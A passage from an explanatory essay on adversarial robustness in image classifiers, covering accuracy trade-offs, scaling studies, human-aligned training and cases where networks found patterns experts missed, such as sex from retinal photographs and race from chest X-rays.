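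Reznik and colleagues give ImageNet figures for the robust networks in their study of human judgements. The figures below for ordinary networks come from torchvision, a widely used software library, which publishes them for its own networks of the same design.

| Design | Ordinary network, standard accuracy | Robust network, standard accuracy | Robust network, robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
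| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4% | 78.8% | 60.1% |

The most robust of their networks, a Swin-L with 197 million parameters, has 79.7% standard and 62.3% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy figures all come from a sample of 1,000 pictures, so each could be off by two or three points. Still, a loss of about six points on ImageNet is a fair estimate for a good robust network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had estimated the loss at about ten points for the type of network it studied.

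### What narrowed the gap

The table tracks the most robust CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the 8/255 budget. A WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design, and the other names follow the same pattern. The last column gives the difference from the ordinary network's 94.8% accuracy.

| Year | Design and extra training pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap |
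|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10, none | 87.1% | 44.0% | 7.6 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10, unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% | 5.1 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% | 3.7 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16, extra photographs | 92.2% | 66.6% | 2.6 |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated | 93.3% | 71.1% | 1.5 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% | 1.1 |

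One early advance was a different training objective. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked pictures. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), separates being right from being stable:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

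Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and KL measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second penalizes any change of answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct, and β sets the weight of this penalty. On the same WideResNet-34-10 design, TRADES raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 53.1% but lowered standard accuracy from 87.1% to 84.9%.

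Training on more data raised both standard and robust accuracy. Two models from a 2020 paper use the same WideResNet-70-16 design. The one trained without extra photographs has 85.3% standard and 57.1% robust accuracy, and the one trained with them has 91.1% and 65.9%. Model size also helped, though less. The paper's smaller WideResNet-28-10, also trained with extra photographs, reached 89.5% and 62.8%.

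The generated pictures are more informative about what robustness discards, because they come from image generators trained on CIFAR-10 itself and so add no observations of the world. With 20 million of them, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 92.4% standard and 67.3% robust accuracy, both higher than the same design reached in 2020 with extra real photographs. Pictures without new information should not have recovered so much accuracy if adversarial training had lost it only by discarding useful features. Much of the early loss was probably a failure to learn robust features well from 50,000 pictures. The remaining loss is harder to interpret, because nobody trained the leaderboard's ordinary network on the generated pictures.

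Some of the loss in standard accuracy also comes from how the attack is used in training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied training pictures that a network classifies correctly but so narrowly that a change of a tenth of the usual budget can flip the answer. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, weakening the attack on these pictures hardly affected the finished network's robustness, and with a suitable strength its standard accuracy improved. Weakening the attack on all the other pictures removed much of the robustness. So conventional adversarial training loses some accuracy to perturbations that add little robustness. The experiment used one small network and one dataset, and it doesn't measure how much of the accuracy loss in larger networks has this cause.

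Starting from a network already trained on other pictures can also help. A 2019 entry that used this method has the same standard accuracy as the 2018 network, 87.1%, but its robust accuracy is 54.9%, up from 44.0%. More recent work of this kind mostly saves memory. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that about 5% of the parameters in a pretrained vision transformer received two-thirds of the total adversarial training signal. Updating only such parameters gave slightly better robustness than updating all of them. But their fully updated network had 85.0% standard accuracy and 43.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, roughly the leaderboard's level in 2018, so pretraining on ordinary pictures evidently doesn't replace training on a great many CIFAR-like ones.

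A method that seems to make a model robust without lowering its standard accuracy may not make it robust at all. One network on the leaderboard, from 2020, has 93.8% standard accuracy, slightly above the current leader's, but AutoAttack reduces its robust accuracy to 0.3%.

### How far more computing could take it

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the network that tops the table. They first trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss, a mixture of errors on clean and attacked pictures. With perfect generated pictures, one of these is

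$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E doesn't, so it sets a limit on what scale can achieve.

The fitted formula implied that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. A network of 79 million parameters trained on more pictures then beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point. Extrapolating the formula gives a robust accuracy that levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimated would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

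The researchers suspected that the attacked pictures themselves caused the ceiling, so they checked the 2,629 test pictures on which their best network had failed under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified each one. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, around a quarter lower than on the same pictures before the attack. Assuming they would have classified every other test picture correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

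Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures "invalid", meaning they no longer showed their original class. In about 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had changed the picture into something like a recognizable animal of another kind. The rest had become too unclear to name. With the invalid pictures removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

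The match between 90.5% and 90% is weak evidence for such a ceiling. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they misclassified some of the pictures even before the attack, so the attack doesn't explain all their errors. The ceiling is also an extrapolation far beyond any network the team trained. The invalid pictures are better evidence because anyone can look at them. If an attack makes people mistake a horse for a deer, the benchmark still counts "deer" as an error.

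### Since 2024

As of April 2026, no later entry on RobustBench had passed the 73.7%. A modified version of the same network, using a method called MeanSparse, was originally reported at 75.3%, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.1%. Bunzel still lists MeanSparse as the most robust method.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason for the slow progress. They adjusted random noise until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this to collect a sample of the images the network would call a cat, then measured how many directions the sample varied in. For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, it varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, photographs of a single class vary in about 10. If the "cat" region spreads in nearly every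 direction, any picture of a dog is likely to lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust network's regions had far more dimensions than photographs of a single class.

The correlation is informative, but the comparison with people is less so. The low figure comes from photographs, but people also recognize cats in pictures with a good deal of speckle, and each speckled version adds directions to the set of pictures they would accept as a cat. The correlation also doesn't show whether shrinking the region makes a network robust or is just another way of describing a network that is already robust.

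### Gains beyond security

Robust networks can be better starting points for new tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ImageNet-trained networks to 12 other image collections. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new collections. The best perturbation budget varied by collection, so practitioners have to search for it. The result suggests that some of what adversarial training discards was useful mainly on ImageNet, which is close to what Li and colleagues claim about non-robust features.

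Training on adversarial examples can raise a network's accuracy on clean pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie and colleagues trained networks on both clean and attacked pictures, rescaling the networks' internal signals separately for each kind. One large network gained 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. After training, they kept only the settings for clean pictures, so the method is not a defence against attacks.

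Han and colleagues (2021) applied the same technique to medical scans in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training and dual batch normalization*. Six radiologists rated saliency maps for X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. These maps mark the parts of a scan that most affect the network's answer. The radiologists found the maps from adversarially trained networks significantly more interpretable than those from ordinary networks, and the maps from adversarially trained networks with separate rescaling more interpretable again. With enough training data and separate rescaling, the adversarially trained networks were as accurate as ordinary ones. Han and colleagues also checked the results on 22,433 X-rays from an outside source.

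This is the best evidence that models can be made robust without hurting performance in a field where mistakes matter. But the labels for large X-ray collections mostly come from radiologists' reports. If adversarial training had removed a sign of disease that radiologists can't see, a test against those labels could easily have missed the loss. Radiologists may also like a map because the network now uses only the signs they know, which makes it easier to trust but possibly less useful for discovering new signs.

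### Changes the training did not cover

Robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to others. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe how training a network against L-infinity attacks typically weakens it against L2 attacks. They train separate copies of a network, one for each goal, and repeatedly average their parameters. They report that this reduces both this conflict and the loss of standard accuracy.

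According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and worst-case robustness fell below random guessing. Changes to a network's design can help a little. Singh, Croce and Hein found that replacing the first layer of some ImageNet networks with a small stack of convolutions improved robustness to attacks under norms not used in training.

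Adversarial training has mixed effects on how well networks handle natural changes to images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that it made networks better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise alters, and more on broad patterns, which fog alters. It could therefore make a camera system less reliable in bad weather.

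### Training networks to see as people do

Adversarial training makes networks somewhat more human-like. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work in which Golan and colleagues showed people pictures that an ordinary and a robust network disagreed about, and people tended to agree with the robust one. But robust networks still disagree with people far more than people disagree with one another, so other researchers train networks directly on human behaviour.

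One way to make a network more human-like is to train it on similarity judgements, in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) found that simply fitting a network's internal representation to these judgements harmed its performance on other tasks. The judgements show that a dog is more like a cat than like a lorry, but they contain little information about how to tell two breeds of dog apart, and the fitting disturbed distinctions the network already made. A method that adjusted the broad arrangement of pictures in the representation while preserving each picture's near neighbours improved accuracy when the network had only a few examples to learn from.

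Muttenthaler and colleagues took this further in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They fitted one model to human judgements, used it to produce a much larger set of human-like judgements, and trained other networks on those. The networks matched people's answers better, learned better from few examples, and coped better with changed conditions. Human knowledge of how things group together seems to help most when data are scarce.

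Attention maps give a similar result. Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of a picture that networks relied on with the parts that people marked as important. Among the 84 networks they examined, the most accurate had begun to match people less well. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the human maps, the networks matched people better and became more accurate, so greater accuracy did not require moving away from human strategies, at least on ImageNet.

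People also tend to recognize objects by shape. Geirhos and colleagues (*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, 2019) tested people and networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People classified the pictures by shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which makes texture useless, raised the network's rate to 81% but cut its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on repainted and ordinary pictures together, then briefly on ordinary ones alone, gave 76.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

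Mummadi and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found no clear link between a network's preference for shape and its resistance to noise and blur. They attribute the improved resistance to the variety of styles in the training pictures. The network prevented from using texture lost 16 points, but the benefit from the repainted pictures did not require that restriction.

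### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is more strictly constrained, because it first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as "has a hooked beak", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues (2020) tested this on bird photos and knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. On the bird task, which has 200 species and 112 concepts, an ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model that learned the concepts and the species together identified 80.1%, and one that learned them separately identified 76.0%.

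On knee X-rays, the constraint did not reduce accuracy. The task was to predict a radiologist's grade for the severity of arthritis, and the bottleneck model's typical error was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network. This is unsurprising, because radiologists assign the grade from signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, which were among the concepts. The constraint also helped on bird images when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds between training and testing, because no concept described the background.

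Writing out concepts for every class is laborious, so *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023) uses a language model to propose them. The resulting ImageNet model reached about 72% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Part of the loss comes from an added rule that each class may depend on only a few concepts.

These figures may understate the loss from the constraint. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that bottlenecks leak information. A model usually passes on a probability, such as 0.73 for "hooked beak", instead of a yes or no, and after training the exact value can encode extra information about the species. This leakage may explain part of the advantage of learning concepts and species together. A model that leaks in this way can appear to reason in human terms while still using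 patterns that nobody named.

### What labels from people can reward

All these measurements depend on labels that people supplied or approved, which limits what we can learn from them about hidden patterns. ImageNet's builders searched the web for each class and kept the pictures in which paid workers confirmed the object. This removes pictures whose true class people can't make out, which are the ones on which a hidden pattern would have the advantage.

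Models can still score well on a benchmark labelled by people by using patterns people cannot see, as the networks trained on seemingly mislabelled pictures did, but only where those patterns predict the labels people gave. A human-like constraint that does not lower accuracy on ImageNet may therefore still lower it on a task whose labels come from biopsies.

Robust accuracy is measured partly on images that Bartoldson and colleagues found to be invalid, because people now see another animal in them or nothing at all. The original label still counts as the correct answer, and a network could give it only by using traces of the original image that people miss. Reaching 100% would therefore require networks to depart from human vision, although the test is meant to bring them closer to it.

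## Scientific cases in which models found patterns experts had missed

Medical records contain facts that nobody can reliably read off a scan, such as the patient's sex or whether the patient had a heart attack years later. If a network predicts such a fact from the scan alone, it has probably found a pattern that people miss. Several networks have made such predictions, and their results are the best reason to worry that making networks robust would discard knowledge.

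But experts can also miss patterns that aren't fragile. If the blood vessels in men's eyes were slightly longer than those in women's, people might not notice until someone measured thousands of eyes, yet an attacker would have to redraw the vessels to hide the difference. These cases are evidence against adversarial training only if the patterns the models found are fragile.

Most of the medical studies report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts sex, it is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

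### Sex and heart risk in photographs of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. A journal published the study in 2018. These are the results for 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study:

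| Predicted from the photograph | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 by guessing |
| Age | Wrong by 3.3 years on average | 7.1 years if the guess is always the average age |
| Systolic blood pressure | Wrong by 11.4 mmHg on average | 14.6 mmHg if the guess is always the average |
| Current smoker | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 by guessing |
| Major cardiac event within five years | AUC 0.70 | 0.72 for a standard risk calculator |

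The result for sex surprised eye specialists, who had not known that sex could be identified from a retina. The cardiac result is much weaker evidence that the network found a new sign of disease. Only 150 people in the test group had a cardiac event, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.74, and age alone gives an AUC of 0.66. Since the network can estimate age to within about three years, it may be predicting cardiac events largely from age.

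Poplin and colleagues tested their networks on two groups of patients, but both came from the same sources as the training data. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the earlier result for predicting sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on 175,825 UK Biobank photographs. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the model reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%, and that its accuracy fell to 78.6% on outside data. If the sexes were about equally represented, the model kept roughly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, so most of the signal is not specific to UK Biobank, though some of it may be.

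### What gives away a person's sex

To find the source of the signal, Poplin and colleagues used attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that a network weights most heavily. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But they came from smaller, less accurate networks trained for the purpose, so they don't directly show what the main network used. In Korot and colleagues' model, the important region was the fovea, which provides sharp central vision. Either several parts of the eye carry the signal or the maps are not very reliable.

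Another approach is to measure features that eye doctors already have names for. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same group, which combined measurements of vessel position, optic disc shape and colour in young adults to predict sex, reaching an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue light than men's, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

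In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell men's and women's eyes apart in photographs of the retina. They studied visualisations of what the network responded to and wrote down 14 possible differences between the sexes. Nine of these appeared in a separate set of photographs, and five of the nine appeared again in another set. For example, men's eyes had longer, more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance at judging sex from a retina, and their performance improved significantly.

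This is good evidence that part of the signal was merely unfamiliar. The two groups used different methods, and both found sex differences in the colour around the disc and in the vessels of the upper outer retina. Still, there is a large gap between the 0.779 reached with hand-measured features and the networks' 0.97. Some of that gap may come from differences in the people studied and the amount of data, since the 0.779 comes from a simple statistical model of young adults. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

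A feature that people can identify isn't necessarily robust. Vessel length probably is, because changing the brightness by a few levels can't add a branch that people would see. The darkness of the area around the disc may be less robust. If that area is on average four brightness levels darker in men, an attacker allowed to change every pixel by four levels can erase the average difference, even though any doctor could be taught to look for it. Poplin and colleagues did not attack their networks, so their results don't show how much of the 0.97 depends on features that such small changes can erase.

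*Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets* (Ilanchezian et al., 2021) used a network that processed small patches of the retina separately and averaged the evidence from them. The network predicted gender about as well as a standard one, so the signal doesn't require a complicated pattern that spans the whole eye. But Goh also built his fragile "ensembles" by averaging many weak clues, so the signal could still be easy to attack.

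### Recorded race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The researchers treat race as a social category rather than a biological one, so the networks must have picked up physical or technical differences that correlate with it.

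Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on each of three chest X-ray collections, and the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99. When they tested each network on the other two collections, the AUC was still between 0.96 and 0.98. Performance transferred less well for chest CT scans, where the AUC for a whole scan fell from 0.96 to 0.87 on one outside collection and 0.90 on another.

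They then tried to find out what the networks were using. The table gives AUC values, mostly for one public collection of chest X-rays. Ranges cover different racial groups, datasets or types of model.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightest parts, such as bone, flattened | 0.96 |
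| X-rays, after training on patients with equal disease rates | 0.75 |
| X-rays with random noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with the most influential regions covered | 0.67 or more |

The obvious explanations don't account for the result on their own. When the researchers equalised disease rates in the training data, the AUC fell to 0.75. That could reflect a smaller training set, but it might also mean that signs of disease contribute more than the labels alone suggest, so this figure deserves more caution than the others.

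Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the feature their networks used to predict race. In most cases, a network given only one-ninth of the image did almost as well as one given all of it. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site still predicted race, so the result did not depend on differences between machines or sites.

Models seem to predict race partly from how staff take and process X-rays. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that technical settings affected race predictions in two widely used collections. These settings can differ between groups of patients even within one hospital, for instance if staff use a portable machine more often for one group. That part of the signal would be an artefact in Buckner's sense, a systematic trace of the instrument and the way people use it. Lotter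 also found that correcting for these differences reduced a known bias in diagnosis, so learning where the pattern came from had a practical benefit in this case.

### What filters and noise can tell us about robustness

Gichoya and colleagues also split X-rays into broad structure and fine detail. Predictions stayed accurate on images with only the broad structure, until these were badly blurred, and on images with only the fine detail, some of which looked so empty that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

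The fine detail that predicts race looks like the best example of a pattern that adversarial training would discard, because such training tends to shift a network from fine detail towards broad patterns. But broad patterns also predict race here, so a robust network would probably keep much of its ability to predict it, even if it lost every clue in the fine detail.

In the filter tests, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained new networks on the filtered pictures, as they explain in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the study. The tests therefore show what information each kind of picture contains. They don't directly measure robustness, which here means whether a network trained on ordinary X-rays could still work on filtered ones.

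In the noise test, they added noise only at the testing stage, which is closer to an attack. But random noise mostly cancels out, while an attacker's changes add up, as in the panda example. If a feature gives all n pixels weights of the same size, an attacker who can change each pixel by ε can shift the feature √n times as much as random noise with a standard deviation of ε typically does. The largest X-rays in the resolution tests had 320 × 320 pixels, so √n is 320. The preprint gives the noise variance as 0.1, which is a standard deviation of about 0.32. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could match the typical effect of that noise by changing each pixel by 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. A feature can therefore survive noise that visibly ruins an X-ray and still be easy to reverse with a change too small to see.

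A more relevant check tested the networks on photographs of X-rays instead of the original digital files. Photographing an X-ray alters faint pixel patterns, and the networks did worse on the photographs but still better than guessing. Some of the signal therefore survives being photographed, but this doesn't show whether it would survive changes designed to fool the networks.

The X-ray case also complicates the argument for keeping hidden patterns. Gichoya and colleagues warn that a diagnostic model could use race without any radiologist noticing. They doubt that developers could remove the information about race without ruining the images. If much of that information is robust, adversarial training won't remove it either.

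### Protein shapes and interaction fingerprints

Buckner speculates that protein folding parallels the image experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain was long one of the hardest problems in biology. He suggests that networks may succeed at it by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread along the chain that, like non-robust features, people can't grasp.

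In the field's 2018 blind competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold showed that it could predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. In *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (2020), Senior and colleagues report good structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best method. Biologists already knew part of what the system used. Two positions in a protein chain that tend to mutate together across related species often touch in the folded protein, and earlier methods relied on this too.

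The fingerprints come from a different project than AlphaFold. In *Deciphering interaction fingerprints from protein molecular surfaces using geometric deep learning* (2020), Gainza and colleagues started with proteins whose shape was already known and predicted which parts of the surface would bind to other molecules. Their network examined patches of the surface, described by properties that chemists understand, such as curvature and electric charge. Each fingerprint therefore describes only a patch of the surface and doesn't explain how AlphaFold predicts folding. The fingerprints seem to be real, because in 2023 researchers used them to design new proteins that bound to chosen targets in the laboratory, including the spike protein of the coronavirus.

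In *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, Jha and colleagues (2021) searched for the small changes to amino-acid chains that would most disrupt the predictions of RoseTTAFold, a protein-folding network similar to AlphaFold. In the worst case, the predicted structure moved by an average of about 34 ångströms, roughly the width of a small protein.

This looks like an adversarial example, but nobody can confirm by looking that an altered protein keeps its shape, whereas anyone can see that an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Jha and colleagues assume that the protein's shape usually stays the same, because biologically similar chains tend to fold alike. However, a single substitution can matter a great deal, and one in haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease. A network trained to ignore every small change in a chain would be wrong about such cases. The protein example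 supports the idea that models can predict things that people don't understand, but it doesn't show that the patterns are non-robust in the sense used for images.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Chess provides a rare case in which researchers extracted patterns from a machine and taught them to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had found many human concepts encoded in its network, but Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack.

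AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected. At each step t, the position produces a pattern of activity in the network, written z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for a rejected one. They looked for a direction v in that activity that satisfied

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ge v^{\top}z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t.$$

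The vector v picks out something that is more present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose than in the plans it rejected. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in v keeps it simple, although the inequality needs some margin to rule out v = 0. Reversing the inequality makes v pick out something the chosen plan avoids.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways. First, for each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it, trained that version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked whether v was easier to rebuild from the network activity in AlphaZero's own games than from that in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

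Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
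| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Across the 13 concepts tested, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with those counts and an overall gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of seven, which is still reasonable evidence that the players got better.

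It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. As a control for the machine student, the researchers trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from those. They had no similar control for the grandmasters, such as a second group who studied random AlphaZero positions, which would have helped to separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

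The study shows that some of what a strong network has learned may be teachable, even if nobody can put it into words. But the first filter removed nearly all of the concepts, and the study provides little evidence about those.

This case also provides little evidence about fragility. In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues mention that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The evidence comes from Go, where *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), by Lan and colleagues, showed that adding one or two meaningless stones to a position could make strong programs choose moves that even a beginner would recognise as bad. Nobody has linked that weakness to the concepts the grandmasters learned.

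One of the puzzles shows why robustness is hard to define for chess. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but only because that pawn has moved one square. A network trained to give the same answer whenever a position changes by one pawn could not learn this idea. Lan and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only changes that leave the best move the same. Checking that a change meets this condition takes an expert or a strong program.

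### Judges' decisions and defendants' faces

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used a network to suggest hypotheses about how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A network that received only a defendant's police photograph accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions.

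To find out what the network had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed pairs of faces for which it made different predictions. They used an image generator trained on such photographs, so that every altered picture was still a plausible face. Changing the pixels directly in whatever direction most altered the prediction, as an attacker does to make an adversarial example, might have produced what looked like the same face with a little noise. People then looked at the generated pairs and described the differences they saw.

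Two descriptions stood out, well groomed and fuller-faced, and judges were less likely to jail defendants who fit either one. Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people rate the original photographs for these qualities, and the ratings helped predict the judges' decisions even after accounting for race and facial features that psychologists had already studied.

The result is a new hypothesis about judges, but it gives little support to keeping non-robust features. Anything in a face that influences judges must be something people can perceive, even if nobody had named it. The method also ruled out tiny changes to the pixels, so it could not have found a pattern that exists only in such changes, yet it still discovered something new. Similarly, once people knew where to look, they could see the differences that Delavari and colleagues taught to ophthalmologists.

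### Retraining the networks to be robust

The retina and X-ray studies bear most directly on whether to remove non-robust features. Their inputs are images, so the usual limits on perturbation size apply, and their labels come from records rather than from someone looking at the image. But the studies don't compare their models with robust networks. Han and colleagues came close to making this comparison when they found that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy on medical scans, but their models mostly predicted what radiologists had already reported.

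A successful attack on an existing network would show that it uses fragile features, but not that the prediction requires them. An ordinary network that predicts sex from the retina would very likely be easy to fool, even if the sexes also differ in robust ways.

The better test is to train a second network adversarially on the same photographs and see how well it predicts sex. Researchers could repeat this at several perturbation budgets and test every network on photographs both from the original source and from hospitals that contributed no training data.

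| Robust network compared with the ordinary one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About as accurate everywhere | The pattern is unknown to experts but robust |
| Less accurate on the original source only | The discarded features were tied to particular cameras, clinics or patients |
| Less accurate everywhere | Either the discarded features carried general information, or the network had too little data or capacity to learn the robust ones |

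Researchers could repeat the training with more photographs and larger networks to separate the two explanations in the last row. On CIFAR-10, extra data recovered much of the accuracy that had at first seemed lost to adversarial training. If the drop in accuracy on retinal photographs stayed the same as the data grew, that would be much better evidence that adversarial training was discarding real information about the eye.

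The fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues would be a useful second test. Researchers would imperceptibly alter photographs of men's retinas so that a model classified them as female, and photographs of women's retinas so that it classified them as male. They would then train a new network on these photographs with the swapped labels and test it on unaltered photographs from another hospital. If it scored clearly above 50%, the fragile features would have to carry information about sex. That would go beyond the CIFAR-10 result, because ophthalmologists not trained for this task could only guess the patient's sex from the same photographs.

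## Cases in which hidden patterns misled or could be exploited

Networks that predict sex from photographs of the retina seem to rely on something about the eye, because much of their accuracy carried over to photographs from outside the original dataset. Other medical networks have scored well largely by recognising where a picture came from. In the board game Go, a program stronger than any human has lost to opponents that amateurs can beat.

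### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new X-rays from both sources and from a group of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' reports. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The table gives AUC values.

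| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
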